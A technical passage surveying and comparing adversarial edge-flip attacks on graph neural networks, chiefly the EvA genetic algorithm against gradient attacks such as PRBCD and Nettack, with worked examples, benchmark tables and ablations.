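Dai and colleagues introduced two search attacks alongside GradArgmax in 2018. The first, GeneticAlg, is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of modified graphs and repeatedly replaces the weaker graphs with new ones built from the stronger. It ranks the graphs by fitness, which is the model's loss on each graph. Crossover and mutation produce the new graphs. Crossover takes two good graphs, keeps every edge they share, and adds a random selection of the edges that only one of them has. Mutation moves one end of a modified edge to another node. Dai and colleagues used a population of 100 graphs and ten rounds, or about 1,000 evaluations per attack.

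The second search attack, RL-S2V, uses reinforcement learning. The attacker changes one edge at a time but receives a reward only after the last change, which is +1 if the model's prediction is wrong and −1 if it is right. During training, the attacker learns to estimate the best final reward still reachable after each possible change. With perfect estimates, t–u in Example 1 would have a value of +1 when two flips are allowed, because u–w can follow it. A greedy attacker uses only the immediate effect of t–u, which lowers the score from −1 to −2. In Example 2, t–u would also have a value of +1, because the attacker can follow it with a dummy move that leaves the graph unchanged.

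The neural network's estimates are approximate, and the network can't learn the value of a pair of flips from experience unless the attacker tries both together during training. To make training practical, Dai and colleagues split the choice of an edge into two choices of a node. On a graph the size of CoraML, the attacker would score 2,810 nodes twice instead of scoring 3.9 million node pairs once. The first node's value is the highest value achievable with any second node, so the split doesn't change which edge is optimal.

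The node classification tests allowed only one deletion, so neither method could exploit interactions. Dai and colleagues note that two deletions would have reduced accuracy to 60% or lower, but they ruled out a second because the nodes have few links and losing two might change a node's true label.

Dai and colleagues also attacked a model that classifies whole graphs by their number of connected components. On graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, with two propagation steps, GradArgmax reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, RL-S2V to 42.9% and GeneticAlg to 39.9%. They suggest that this gap is large because the model pools all its node representations into one before classifying the graph, which makes the gradients of most edges look alike. This explanation does not involve interactions between edge changes.

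*Projective Ranking-based GNN Evasion Attacks* (2022) criticizes GradArgmax more directly, for ignoring the "long-term" benefit of a change and because it can face zero gradients. Both problems occur in Example 1. The paper also notes that a strategy learned by reinforcement learning may not transfer to a different budget. Its method ranks individual changes by their estimated benefit, so it takes little computation to adapt to a new budget. But a ranking gives each flip only one position, so it can't represent that two flips are useful only together or only separately.

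*Derivative-free optimization adversarial attacks for graph convolutional networks* describes a later search attack on single nodes. The attack represents each candidate as a short list of the nodes whose link to the target should change. With N nodes and Δ permitted changes, this reduces the number of candidates from about 2^N to about N^Δ. The attack works with any optimiser that needs only loss values. The study tried five on one node of the Cora graph, and all of them, including plain random search, found effective changes, so that node was probably too easy to show much about the quality of the search. In a wider test on Cora, the attack succeeded on more than 95% of targets with at most eight edge changes.

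Search is also useful when the attacker does more than flip edges. *GraphTextack* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) uses an evolutionary search to add nodes to a graph, choosing their links and features together.

### The EvA algorithm

EvA, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, is a genetic algorithm for attacks on many nodes at once. It runs as follows:

1. **Start with random candidates.** Number every node pair in the graph. A candidate is a list of δ of these numbers, one for each flip in the budget. Each flip in the first population joins or separates a random attacked node and a random node from the whole graph.
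2. **Measure fitness.** Apply each candidate's flips and compute the model's accuracy on the attacked nodes. Lower accuracy is better.
3. **Select parents.** Keep the best candidates. To choose a parent for a new one, draw two candidates at random and take the better of the two, which is called a tournament.
4. **Cross over.** Cut both parents' lists at the same random places and build the new list from alternating segments.
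5. **Mutate.** Replace each entry of the new list with a random flip with probability 0.01.
6. **Repeat** from step 2 with the new population.

The list takes far less memory than a table with one entry per node pair. On CoraML, a candidate with 76 flips takes 76 integers, while the table would take 3.9 million. The list also keeps each candidate within budget, because crossover and mutation never make it longer. If the same flip appears twice, it counts once, and the candidate uses less than its full budget.

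Mutation in EvA is targeted, meaning that every new flip must have at least one endpoint among the attacked nodes. It is also adaptive, meaning that this endpoint can't be a node the model already mislabels, because further changes there would gain nothing. A mislabelled node can still be the other endpoint, where it may help make the model mislabel a new neighbour.

The targeting rule excludes some flips that could interact usefully. If the attacked nodes are a tenth of CoraML, it permits about 750,000 of the 3.9 million node pairs. Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe this as restricting the search to the receptive field, but a two-layer GCN also uses edges between a target's neighbours and nodes one step further away. The rule permits such an edge only if one of its endpoints is under attack. In Example 1, if t were the only attacked node, EvA could not propose u–w, so it would never measure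 the pair of flips. It could still link t directly to w if the attacker had access to t.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues evaluate 1,024 candidates in a single forward pass by placing the modified graphs side by side as one large graph with no edges between the copies. Information can't pass from one copy to another, so the model's predictions are correct for all of them. For CoraML, the combined graph has about 2.9 million nodes and 8 million edges. The amount of arithmetic is the same as in 1,024 separate runs, but a GPU does it much faster this way. An attacker with less memory can combine fewer copies per pass.

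| Setting | CoraML | Ogbn-Arxiv |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates in the population | 1,024 | 45 |
| Steps | 500 | 300 for each subset |
| Subsets of attacked nodes | 1 | 98 |
| Candidate evaluations | 512,000 | 1.3 million |

Both use 30 cuts in crossover and a mutation rate of 0.01. At that rate, mutation leaves about 47% of new lists of 76 flips unchanged. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that a higher rate weakened the attack.

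### One generation on a small graph

Suppose an attacker has three flips to use against three nodes, p, q and s. The model scores each node by averaging its value with its neighbours' values, and mislabels the node if the average is positive. Node p has one neighbour, q has none and s has four. All three nodes and their neighbours have the value −1. Three other nodes, a, b and c, each have the value +1.5.

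Linking q to any one of a, b or c raises q's score to +0.25 and changes its label. Node p needs two such links, since its score is −0.17 after one and +0.25 after two. Node s still has a negative score after three links. The attacker can therefore cause at most two errors, which takes two flips on p and one on q.

The first population has four random candidates.

| Candidate | Flips | Mislabelled | Accuracy |
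|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p–a, p–b, s–a | p | 2/3 |
| 2 | s–b, p–a, q–b | q | 2/3 |
| 3 | s–a, s–b, p–b | None | 3/3 |
| 4 | p–a, s–b, s–c | None | 3/3 |

Candidate 1 contains two flips that interact, p–a and p–b. Neither causes an error alone, so each has a single-flip effect of zero on accuracy, but together they cause one error. Candidates 3 and 4 each contain only one of the two flips, so they do not produce this error.

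Candidate 1 beats candidate 3 in the first tournament, and candidate 2 beats candidate 4 in the second. Crossover with a single cut after the second entry takes p–a and p–b from candidate 1 and q–b from candidate 2. The new candidate causes both errors and reduces accuracy to 1/3, the best possible result for the attack.

A cut after the first entry would break up the pair instead. The new list would be p–a, p–a, q–b, which contains only two distinct flips and causes an error only at q. Mutation could still repair the list by replacing one copy of p–a. The replacement must touch p or s because q is already mislabelled, and if it is p–b or p–c, the candidate again causes both errors.

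### What half a million samples can find

CoraML has 7.8 trillion possible pairs of flips, and the targeting rule still allows about 280 billion of them. EvA evaluates 512,000 candidates, each containing 2,850 pairs, so it could test at most 1.5 billion pairs, or about 0.5% of those the rule allows. The actual number is far lower because successive generations share most of their flips.

The chance that a particular pair of flips appears in the first population is about 1 in 100,000. Later populations don't improve the odds much. Mutation introduces about 780 new flips per generation, or 390,000 over the whole run. If every candidate already had one flip of the pair throughout the run, the chance that mutation would add the other to at least one of them would be about 40%. If only one candidate had the first flip, the chance would be about 0.05%. EvA will therefore usually miss a pair that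 has no substitutes, even though it would score the pair correctly.

The initial population is much more likely to contain a successful pair of flips when many different pairs would work. Suppose that linking a node to any two of 500 wrong-class nodes changes its label. On average, about one candidate in the initial population then has two such links. The same is true for every other attacked node that is equally vulnerable, so the population already includes many successful pairs, spread across different candidates.

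Using accuracy as the fitness also makes it easier for a search to keep one flip of a pair until it finds the other. In Example 1, t–u alone makes the target's score more negative, but the label stays correct and accuracy doesn't change. A search using accuracy therefore doesn't penalize t–u, whereas one using the margin would tend to discard it. Most flips in a random first population change no labels either, so including t–u puts a set at little disadvantage until a more useful flip could take its place. A greedy attacker, by contrast, chooses each flip by its immediate effect.

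The disadvantage is that accuracy doesn't measure partial progress. Two candidates tie if one brings a node to the edge of misclassification and the other leaves it unaffected. On a set of 281 attacked nodes, accuracy changes in steps of about 0.36 percentage points, so the population must be varied enough for some candidates to cause another misclassification by chance.

### How interacting flips survive crossover

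Suppose a candidate contains two interacting flips at random places in its list. With one cut, the new list takes both places from the same parent about two thirds of the time. With an even number k of random cuts, the probability is

½ · ( 1 + 1/(k + 1) )

which gives 16/31, or about 52%, for 30 cuts. The many cuts that EvA uses therefore almost remove the tendency of nearby entries to stay together, and each flip comes from either parent nearly independently.

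Even when a new candidate inherits both positions from the same parent, that parent may not have the pair. If only one parent has it, the candidate inherits both flips about a third of the time with one cut and about a quarter of the time with 30 cuts.

Selection has to make up for these losses. Assume that every member of the next generation has two parents and that each parent wins its own tournament of two. On average, each candidate then takes part in four tournaments per generation. The best candidate wins all four, while a middling one wins two. With 30 cuts, the best candidate passes on

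- a given single flip to about two new candidates,
- a given pair to about one, and
- a given triple to about half of one.

A useful single flip can spread quickly from one strong candidate, but a pair is copied barely often enough to persist, and a triple tends to disappear. Keeping the best candidates, as EvA also does, therefore matters because as long as the original remains in the population, it can produce about one new copy of the pair in each generation, and the copies can reproduce too.

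Once a pair becomes common, crossover is much less likely to break it up. Copies inherited from the same ancestor have the two flips at the same positions in the list, so if both parents have such copies, the new candidate always inherits the pair. But if the parents have the same flip at different positions, the new candidate may inherit it twice or not at all. GeneticAlg avoids this problem because it always keeps the edges that both parents share.

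The general theory of genetic algorithms supports this account. *The structure of evolutionary exploration* shows that crossover leaves the frequency of each entry unchanged and only breaks the dependencies between entries. *The Exact Schema Theorem* (2011) describes the end point as linkage equilibrium, where the frequency of a combination equals the product of the frequencies of its parts. Suppose half of the population has both flips of a pair at fixed places and the other half has neither. At linkage equilibrium, 25% of candidates would have both. One round of crossover with 30 cuts and no selection reduces the share from 50% to about 38%, and further rounds bring it close to 25%.

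Crossover can create pairs of flips as well as break them up, and the balance depends on how common the two flips are. If each flip is in 80% of candidates, 64% of candidates have both at linkage equilibrium, when the flips occur independently of each other, even if selection never favours the pair itself. If each is in 1%, only 0.01% have both. Two flips that are useful only together start out rare, as in the second example.

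Crossover is still useful, and is best suited to combining groups of flips that don't interact with each other, even when the flips within each group do. *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* (2014) proves that crossover speeds up the search on a standard test problem where fitness is the number of ones in a string. The result covers any number of cuts, provided that crossover is applied rarely enough. Each entry in the string contributes separately to fitness, so combining the good parts of two strings always helps. Much of a global attack has the same structure. If one candidate misleads p, another misleads q, and the two nodes are far apart in the graph, crossover can combine both successes at once.

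Comparing attacks with different numbers of cuts would show whether the losses matter in practice. If breaking up pairs were a serious problem, an attack with one cut should do better than one with 30, especially if each candidate's list were sorted to put flips at the same node next to each other. Mutation could also preserve interactions better by changing only one end of a flip, as GeneticAlg does, instead of replacing the whole flip, as EvA does. The new flip then still shares a node with the old one and may interact with the same partners.

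### Attacking subsets of nodes in turn

On a graph as large as Ogbn-Arxiv, a population of random candidates covers too little of the search space. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore use a strategy they call divide and conquer:

1. Split the attacked nodes into subsets. For Ogbn-Arxiv they use 98 subsets of about 500 nodes.
2. Give each subset a share of the budget in proportion to the number of edges that touch it.
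3. Run EvA on the first subset and apply the best flips it finds.
4. Run EvA on the next subset, starting from the graph as changed so far, and continue until every subset has had its turn.
5. Evaluate the final graph with all the flips in place.

Dividing the nodes into two equal halves reduces the number of possible candidates to roughly its square root, so the same number of evaluations covers the remaining space much better. However, EvA no longer optimizes all the flips together. Its search over the second half accounts for interactions with the flips already made for the first, but its search over the first half can't account for flips made later. In this respect, divide and conquer is a greedy attack that adds a large block of flips at each step instead of one.

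With 98 equal subsets, about 99% of pairs of flips fall into different subsets. Most of these pairs are far apart in the graph and wouldn't interact anyway, so the loss may be small. Splitting the nodes so that close neighbours stay in the same subset should reduce it further.

The fixed division of the budget could be a bigger problem. Two subsets with the same number of edges get the same number of flips, even if one contains far more vulnerable nodes. Each search also counts errors only in its own subset, so a flip that causes one error in each of two subsets scores no higher than a flip that causes one error in total. A later flip can also restore the correct label of a node in an earlier subset without lowering its own fitness. The final evaluation includes any such reversals in the reported accuracy but doesn't repair them.

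The strategy doesn't depend on the genetic algorithm, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues also apply it to PRBCD.

### Single targets, degree limits and other objectives

Accuracy can't guide the search when the attacker has only one target, so Akhondzadeh and colleagues use the tanh-margin as the fitness. The plain margin would lead to the same choices, since a tournament depends only on which of two candidates is better, and tanh preserves that order. This fitness measures progress towards a label change, but it also penalises flips that hurt the attack on their own and help only when combined with another flip.

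Some attacks limit how much the degree of each node may grow. To enforce such a limit, a version of EvA ranks the flips in a candidate by how often they occur in the current population, plus a small random number, and adds them back in that order as long as no node exceeds its limit. This ranking scores each flip separately, so it can keep one flip of a pair that works together and drop the other. The risk is smaller than with a ranking by gradient, because two flips that succeed together tend to spread through the population together. On CoraML and Citeseer, the attack instead removes random flips at nodes that exceed their limit until the candidate satisfies the constraint.

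Changing the fitness is also enough to attack quantities that have no useful gradient, such as the share of nodes with a robustness certificate from randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes a vote. Measuring this share for every candidate would be slow, so Akhondzadeh and colleagues draw the random copies once and redraw only the entries that a candidate flips. They also use a tenth of the usual population and 100 steps. For conformal prediction, which gives each node a set of plausible labels, the fitness is either the share of nodes whose set includes the true label, which the attacker tries to lower, or the average set size, which the attacker tries to raise. Either fitness includes the interactions between distant flips that arise through the conformal threshold, without any change to the algorithm.

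## Gradient and search attacks compared at equal budgets

If search finds combinations of edge flips that gradients miss, it should do more damage than a gradient attack given the same number of flips, at least when the budget allows more than one. Published comparisons mostly agree with this, but the attacks they compare usually differ in other ways besides how they treat interactions.

### Attacks on many nodes

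Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran EvA and PRBCD against a two-layer GCN on CoraML, in the inductive setting with five random splits. The GCN correctly labels 81.07% of the attacked nodes on the clean graph. The table gives the accuracy after each attack. The numbers of flips and added errors are estimates based on 281 attacked nodes and about 1,500 edges touching them.

| Budget | Flips | Accuracy after PRBCD | Accuracy after EvA | Gap in points | Errors added by PRBCD | Errors added by EvA |
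|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 76.44% | 74.80% | 1.6 | 13 | 18 |
| 2% | 30 | 73.17% | 68.97% | 4.2 | 22 | 34 |
| 5% | 76 | 66.48% | 52.95% | 13.5 | 41 | 79 |
| 10% | 152 | 58.51% | 41.99% | 16.5 | 63 | 110 |
| 15% | 227 | 52.67% | 37.65% | 15.0 | 80 | 122 |
| 20% | 303 | 47.19% | 35.37% | 11.8 | 95 | 128 |

The standard deviations are around two points, so the gap at 1% could be noise, but the gaps from 5% upwards are too large to be. The six gaps average 10.5 points, close to the 11 that Akhondzadeh and colleagues report across all their experiments. Results are similar on the other citation graphs. With a 10% budget, EvA reduces a GCN's accuracy to 42.93% on Pubmed and 58.33% on Citeseer, while PRBCD reduces it to 55.54% and 74.29%.

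At a 5% budget, EvA adds about one error per flip, so it can't be using two or more separate flips on most of its victims. Either one flip is enough for many of them, or the flips affect several victims at once, for example by joining two attacked nodes. In the first case, a greedy attacker with exact scores could have found many of the same flips, and interactions would have little to do with EvA's lead.

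Akhondzadeh and colleagues added more baselines for the ICLR 2026 version of their paper. According to a third-party summary of that version, accuracy on CoraML at a 10% budget falls to 59.14% under PGD on all node pairs and to 58.29% under what appears to be GR-BCD, the greedy attack that flips edges in batches. PRBCD's result is between the two, at 58.51%. The three attacks account for quite different interactions, but their results are within one percentage point of each other. They may all miss the same combinations of edge flips, or something else may limit them.

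Search attacks don't always beat gradient attacks. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also re-implemented GeneticAlg, the 2018 genetic algorithm, which left accuracy at 68.75% at the same budget, about ten points worse than PRBCD. GeneticAlg evaluates whole sets of flips exactly, as EvA does, so exact evaluation isn't enough without good choices of fitness and mutation.

Attacks with equal budgets can also use different amounts of computation. With the usual settings, PRBCD takes 600 gradient steps and EvA evaluates 512,000 candidates. On Pubmed, the two attacks performed about equally well when both ran for the same time, less than a minute. EvA then improved with more time or memory, while PRBCD hardly changed with more steps or larger blocks. This is an advantage for EvA if the aim is to find the worst case. But an attacker could also use the extra time to run PRBCD many times and keep the best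 result, which the scaling test didn't cover.

### Where the gap narrows or reverses

EvA's lead almost disappears in the transductive setting, where the model sees the whole clean graph during training. Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared three attacks on a GCN in this setting and described EvA as the strongest. All three left accuracy between 58.7% and 60.8% at a 15% budget, and between 56.1% and 57.4% at 20%. EvA therefore led by at most 2.1 and 1.3 points, compared with 15.0 and 11.8 in the inductive setting. The transductive leads are no larger than the typical variation between splits.

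Interactions alone don't easily explain this. A GCN combines edges by the same formula in both settings, and flips at the same node still all affect that node's degree. The trained weights differ, so the interactions may not be equally strong, but it isn't obvious why they would become so much weaker.

On Ogbn-Arxiv, the outcome depends on whether EvA attacks all the nodes at once or one subset after another. When it attacks them all at once, EvA and PRBCD perform similarly, with PRBCD slightly ahead at a 1% budget.

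| Budget on Ogbn-Arxiv | Accuracy after PRBCD | Accuracy after EvA, all nodes at once |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.53% | 70.53% |
| 0.1% | 69.83% | 69.21% |
| 0.5% | 68.64% | 67.59% |
| 1% | 66.27% | 66.86% |

Raising EvA's budget from 1% to 2% lowers accuracy only from 66.86% to 66.80%. The best possible attack would surely gain more from twice as many flips, so the search is failing to use them. Dividing the nodes into subsets lowers accuracy to 61.08% at a 1% budget and 56.31% at 2%. The same strategy also makes PRBCD considerably stronger, though EvA stays ahead when both use it. A fair comparison therefore uses subsets for both attacks or for neither, because comparing EvA with subsets to PRBCD without them would credit search with a gain that gradient attacks can also get.

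In a further test on Ogbn-Arxiv, the attacker had only 1,000 random control nodes and tried to cause errors on 1,500 others. This resembles Example 1, where the attacker controls only u and needs two flips to build a path to the target. At a 1% budget, EvA reduced accuracy to 59.3% and PRBCD to 64.89%, but at 5% the results were almost equal, at 53.92% and 54.7%.

The lead also shrinks on Amazon-Computers, a denser graph that links products often bought together, from 4.3 points at a 1% budget to 1.9 at 10%. Because the graph has many more edges, the same percentage allows thousands of flips, and EvA has to search over much longer lists of flips.

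The order reverses on Pubmed when no node's degree may grow by more than half. For this test, Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared a degree-limited EvA with LRBCD, the version of PRBCD that enforces the same limit. They call EvA consistently better, and on CoraML it is, with 56.09% against 64.41% at a 10% budget. But on Pubmed EvA leads only at smaller budgets:

| Budget on Pubmed, with degree limits | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
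|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRBCD | 65.68% | 60.24% | 56.81% | 54.07% |
| EvA | 63.43% | 61.51% | 61.01% | 60.54% |

EvA hardly improves after 10%, as on Ogbn-Arxiv. Measuring sets of flips exactly is of little use if the search rarely proposes better ones.

Results on defended models vary even more. The summary of the ICLR 2026 version by Akhondzadeh and colleagues gives these accuracies on CoraML after a 10% attack:

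| Model | How it defends | PRBCD | EvA | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | No defence | 59% | 42% | 17 |
| GCN-SVD | Replaces the graph with a low-rank approximation | 70% | 41% | 29 |
| GNNGuard | Gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes | 66% | 45% | 21 |
| RobustGCN | Represents nodes as distributions and discounts uncertain ones | 63% | 52% | 11 |
| Soft Median | Limits the influence of unusual neighbours | 68% | 62% | 6 |

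GCN-SVD looks much stronger than a plain GCN under PRBCD but no stronger under EvA, most likely because the gradient through its low-rank approximation poorly predicts the effect of even a single flip. The gap between the two attacks is smallest for Soft Median, which is differentiable apart from one step that discards small weights. The size of the gap therefore seems to depend on how informative the gradients are as well as on how the edges interact.

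EvA still lowers the GCN's accuracy more than PRBCD does after the GCN has been trained on attacked graphs. After adversarial training with PRBCD, Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured 64.06% accuracy under a 10% PRBCD attack and 49.11% under EvA. The same is true even when the model is trained against EvA.

### One target at a time

In the global tests, EvA maximises errors directly, while PRBCD maximises the tanh-margin, so some of the gap may come from the loss. In a targeted test, both attacks use the tanh-margin, which removes this difference. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran this test on CoraML, attacking one node at a time and raising the budget from one flip up to ten until the node's label changed.

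PRBCD did better with one flip, and EvA did better with two or more. Within ten flips, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two. If the attacks were equally effective, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance only about once in 800 tries, even if no node resisted both. But the difference involves only a small group of hard nodes. If the targets were the 281 test nodes, PRBCD succeeded on 94% of them.

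We would expect this pattern if interactions matter. A single flip has nothing to interact with, so a gradient attacker loses nothing by ignoring interactions. From two flips onwards, an attacker that measures complete sets of flips has information about interactions that the others lack. Of all the comparisons between EvA and PRBCD, this one best supports the claim that gradient attacks miss interactions.

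EvA probably loses at one flip because it doesn't try every candidate. If it did, measuring each flip exactly should make it unbeatable. If every flip must touch the target, there are 2,809 candidates. With its usual settings, EvA's first population would cover about 30% of them. Crossover can't combine anything when each list holds a single flip, and mutation adds about ten flips per step, so a whole run would cover about 89%. EvA would therefore miss a unique successful flip in roughly one run out of nine, although trying all 2,809 would take only three of its 500 steps. PRBCD may also flip edges between the target's neighbours and other nodes, which EvA's targeting rule forbids.

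EvA's weakness at one flip makes its lead over PRBCD at two flips harder to interpret, because EvA could overtake PRBCD even if the flips' effects simply added up. Crossover becomes useful at two flips, since it can combine a good flip from one parent with a good flip from another. There are also usually many more successful sets of two or more flips than successful single flips, so random sampling is more likely to find one.

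PRBCD's rounding problem grows with the budget. When the budget is one flip, its random draws test several of the leading candidates, so they can correct a misleading gradient. The same number of draws covers only a tiny share of the possible sets of ten flips.

The published test doesn't include a greedy attack with exact scores, which would help to separate these explanations because it has no curvature error or rounding but still chooses each flip without accounting for later ones. Ten greedy steps over 2,809 candidates take about 28,000 predictions per node, or 5% of an EvA run with the usual settings. If this attack also failed on about 16 nodes, interactions would be the natural explanation, but if it failed on only two or three, curvature and rounding would be more likely.

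#### Is greedy choice optimal for two flips?

Akhondzadeh and colleagues remark that a greedy approach can find the optimal solution for budgets of up to two flips, and that the problem becomes much harder beyond three. For one flip, this is true if the attacker scores every flip exactly and picks the highest. Gradient scores don't guarantee the optimal solution even for one flip, because curvature error can rank the wrong flip first.

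An attacker who picks two flips greedily can fail even with exact scores. Example 1 shows this when the attacker can't edit the target's edges freely, but it can also happen without that restriction. Suppose a model averages the target's value with its neighbours' values and mislabels the target if the average is positive. The target's value is +0.5, its two neighbours each have value −2, and every other node has value +1.

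| Flips | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −1.17 |
| Add one new neighbour | −0.63 |
| Remove one old neighbour | −0.75 |
| Add two new neighbours | −0.30 |
| Add one and remove one | −0.17 |
| Remove both old neighbours | +0.50 |

A greedy attacker adds a neighbour first, because this raises the score to −0.63, while removing an old neighbour raises it only to −0.75. Its best second flip is to remove an old neighbour, which leaves the score at −0.17 and the label correct. Removing both old neighbours would have changed the label. Each removal raises the score by 0.42 on its own, but the two together raise it by 1.67, which is an interaction of +0.83 beyond the sum of their separate effects.

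The remark also fits poorly with the result it is meant to explain. EvA was already ahead of PRBCD at two flips, but it could at best have tied if PRBCD had found the best pair of flips for every target.

### Greedy exact scoring against gradients

Results for Nettack, a greedy attack that scores flips exactly on a linearised GCN, partly substitute for the missing comparison. In Zügner and colleagues' 2018 tests on a GCN, Nettack left 1% of targets correctly classified on CoraML, and the gradient attack left 3%. Both attacks could change features as well as edges there, and both did so well that there was little room for a difference. On PolBlogs, where they could change only edges, Nettack led by 35 points. Nettack doesn't look ahead to later flips, so an attack can beat gradients by a wide margin without finding the combinations that only a search over whole sets of flips would find.

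The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues compares Nettack and PRBCD on a larger scale. It used about 453,000 training runs, about 354,500 to tune models and 99,000 to evaluate seven attacks. Each attack selects its flips using a substitute model, which is a GCN for both Nettack and PRBCD, and the flips are then tested on a separately trained victim model. Each setting has 50 targets, five splits and three runs, for a total of 750 attacks.

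With one edge flip against a GCN on Cora, PRBCD misleads 32.13% of targets and Nettack 29.60%. The difference, 241 successes against 222, could easily be chance. With two flips, PRBCD misleads 53.87% and Nettack 49.60%, and PRBCD remains the best attack at three, four and five flips. So Nettack's greedy exact scoring doesn't overtake PRBCD's relaxed gradient attack here as the budget grows.

The outcome can be very different on other graphs and victim models. The table shows the share of targets misled in evasion attacks, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack. GraphSAGE is another common GNN.

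| Victim and graph | Attack | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Citeseer | PRBCD | 34.5% | 54.7% | 60.4% | 64.7% |
| GCN, Citeseer | Nettack | 28.1% | 45.3% | 49.9% | 58.9% |
| GCN, Pubmed | PRBCD | 29.6% | 36.5% | 45.7% | 51.5% |
| GCN, Pubmed | Nettack | 33.7% | 55.7% | 57.5% | 58.7% |
| GraphSAGE, Cora | PRBCD | 25.1% | 35.5% | 43.1% | 45.7% |
| GraphSAGE, Cora | Nettack | 22.0% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 60.9% |

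Nettack is the best attack in 36 of 48 cases with two to five flips across the four undefended victims and three citation graphs. On Cora with GraphSAGE, PRBCD leads at one flip and Nettack leads from two onwards. The same happens with GIN, a GNN that usually sums the features of each node's neighbours.

The ranking changes in the same way as in the test of EvA, but here the attack that overtakes PRBCD is greedy. PRBCD can therefore fall behind at two flips for reasons unrelated to evaluating whole sets. For example, its flips may fit the substitute model too closely and work less well on a different victim. This can't explain the EvA result, because PRBCD had direct access to the model there, but rounding could affect PRBCD in both tests.

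Results also depend on which edge flips an attack considers. SGA is a gradient attack that considers only a small subgraph around the target. In the benchmark's Ogbn-Arxiv results, with five flips against a GCN, SGA misleads 58.67% of targets, compared with 39.33% for PRBCD. On Cora, also against a GCN, SGA is weaker than PRBCD at one and two flips. Searching close to the target therefore seems to help most on large graphs, where random blocks of node pairs contain few useful flips. EvA also searches close to the target, so this could explain part of its advantage on a large graph.

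The benchmark's labels can mislead anyone counting wins for gradients and for search. Ngo and colleagues introduce Nettack as a gradient-based attack, but in their appendix they describe it as using discrete search for edges and gradients for features. The appendix description is closer to how Nettack chooses edge flips. The benchmark's seven attacks don't include EvA, so it offers no independent check of EvA's scores.

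As in the EvA comparison, attacks with equal budgets can require different amounts of computation. For 50 targets on Pubmed, Nettack takes about 424 seconds with one flip and 1,754 with five, because it scores the candidates again after every flip. PRBCD takes about 173 seconds with either budget. On Cora with five flips, Nettack is faster, taking 63 seconds compared with 163 for PRBCD.

Ngo and colleagues also warn that the choice of targets can distort such comparisons. Under three of the strongest attacks, the average misclassification rate on Cora is 88% for nodes with one neighbour, 61% for nodes with five and 31% for nodes with ten. To include more high-degree nodes than earlier studies, the benchmark adds the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest degree, along with the ten with the lowest. For PRBCD with three flips on Pubmed, choosing targets by degree changes the misclassification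 rate by about 26 percentage points.

Tuning the models has a smaller but substantial effect. Choosing each model's settings on validation data, instead of fixing them in advance, changes attack success by 5.2 points on average and by as much as 19. On Cora with a GCN, PRBCD leads Nettack by only 2.5 points with one flip and 4.3 with two, so a different choice of targets or model settings could reverse the ranking.

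## Ablations: how much of the advantage of search comes from interactions

EvA scores whole sets of flips, but it also differs from PRBCD in what it maximises, which node pairs it considers and how much computation it uses. Any of these could produce part of its lead. An ablation changes one component of a method at a time, so it can show how much each difference contributes.

### What each component adds

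Akhondzadeh and colleagues started from their own implementation of GeneticAlg, the 2018 genetic algorithm of Dai and colleagues. This version uses cross-entropy as the fitness and lets new flips fall anywhere in the graph. They then added EvA's two main changes, accuracy as the fitness and targeted mutation, separately and together. The table gives a GCN's accuracy on CoraML under each attack, with PRBCD included for comparison. The GCN's accuracy before any attack is 81.07%.

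| Attack | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search with cross-entropy | 80.71% | 80.28% | 78.86% | 76.86% | 75.08% |
| With targeted mutation | 78.50% | 76.65% | 72.52% | 68.75% | 65.33% |
| With accuracy as fitness | 75.08% | 69.39% | 54.02% | 48.32% | 44.41% |
| With both (EvA) | 74.80% | 68.96% | 52.95% | 41.99% | 37.65% |
| PRBCD | 76.44% | 73.17% | 66.48% | 58.51% | 52.67% |

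All four versions of the search measure the joint effect of complete sets of flips, so their scores include every interaction. Yet at a 5% budget the weakest version lowers accuracy by 2 points and the strongest by 28, so scoring whole sets is not enough by itself to make the attack strong. With cross-entropy as the fitness, the search does worse than PRBCD at every budget, even with targeted mutation.

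Most of the improvement comes from changing the fitness function. At 5%, using accuracy as the fitness lowers the result by 24.8 points, while targeted mutation alone lowers it by 6.3. The effects of the two changes overlap, so adding targeted mutation when the fitness is already accuracy lowers the result by only another 1.1 points.

In a separate comparison with EvA, Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that GeneticAlg leaves accuracy at 68.75% at a 10% budget. Their GeneticAlg scores in that comparison match the row with targeted mutation here, apart from rounding, so the 68.75% probably belongs to this improved version. The plain version leaves accuracy at 76.86%. Both versions are weaker attacks than PRBCD.

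### Why cross-entropy wastes flips

Cross-entropy rewards an attacker for making wrong predictions more wrong. Geisler and colleagues showed this on Pubmed by attacking a one-layer GCN with a 1% budget and plotting the margins of the nodes that the attack changed. With cross-entropy, much of the budget went to nodes whose margin was already negative. This happens because the slope of the loss with respect to the true class's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that class. A misclassified node with p = 0.10 gets a weight of 0.90, while a correctly classified node with p = 0.51 gets only 0.49.

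A genetic algorithm has the same problem when it ranks candidates by total cross-entropy, even though it doesn't use gradients. Suppose there are two classes. Candidate X lowers the true-class probability from 0.10 to 0.01 for three misclassified nodes, and candidate Y lowers it from 0.60 to 0.40 for five correctly classified nodes.

| Measure | Candidate X | Candidate Y |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in cross-entropy | 6.9 | 2.0 |
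| Increase in tanh-margin loss | 0.07 | 3.8 |
| New errors | 0 | 5 |

A tournament based on cross-entropy picks X, which causes no errors. The search correctly measures the joint effect of each set of flips on cross-entropy, but it should measure the effect on the number of errors. On CoraML, about 53 of the 281 attacked nodes are misclassified before the attack starts, so the search has many chances to make this mistake. Dai and colleagues didn't have this problem in 2018 because they attacked one node or one graph at a time, which left no other nodes to waste flips on.

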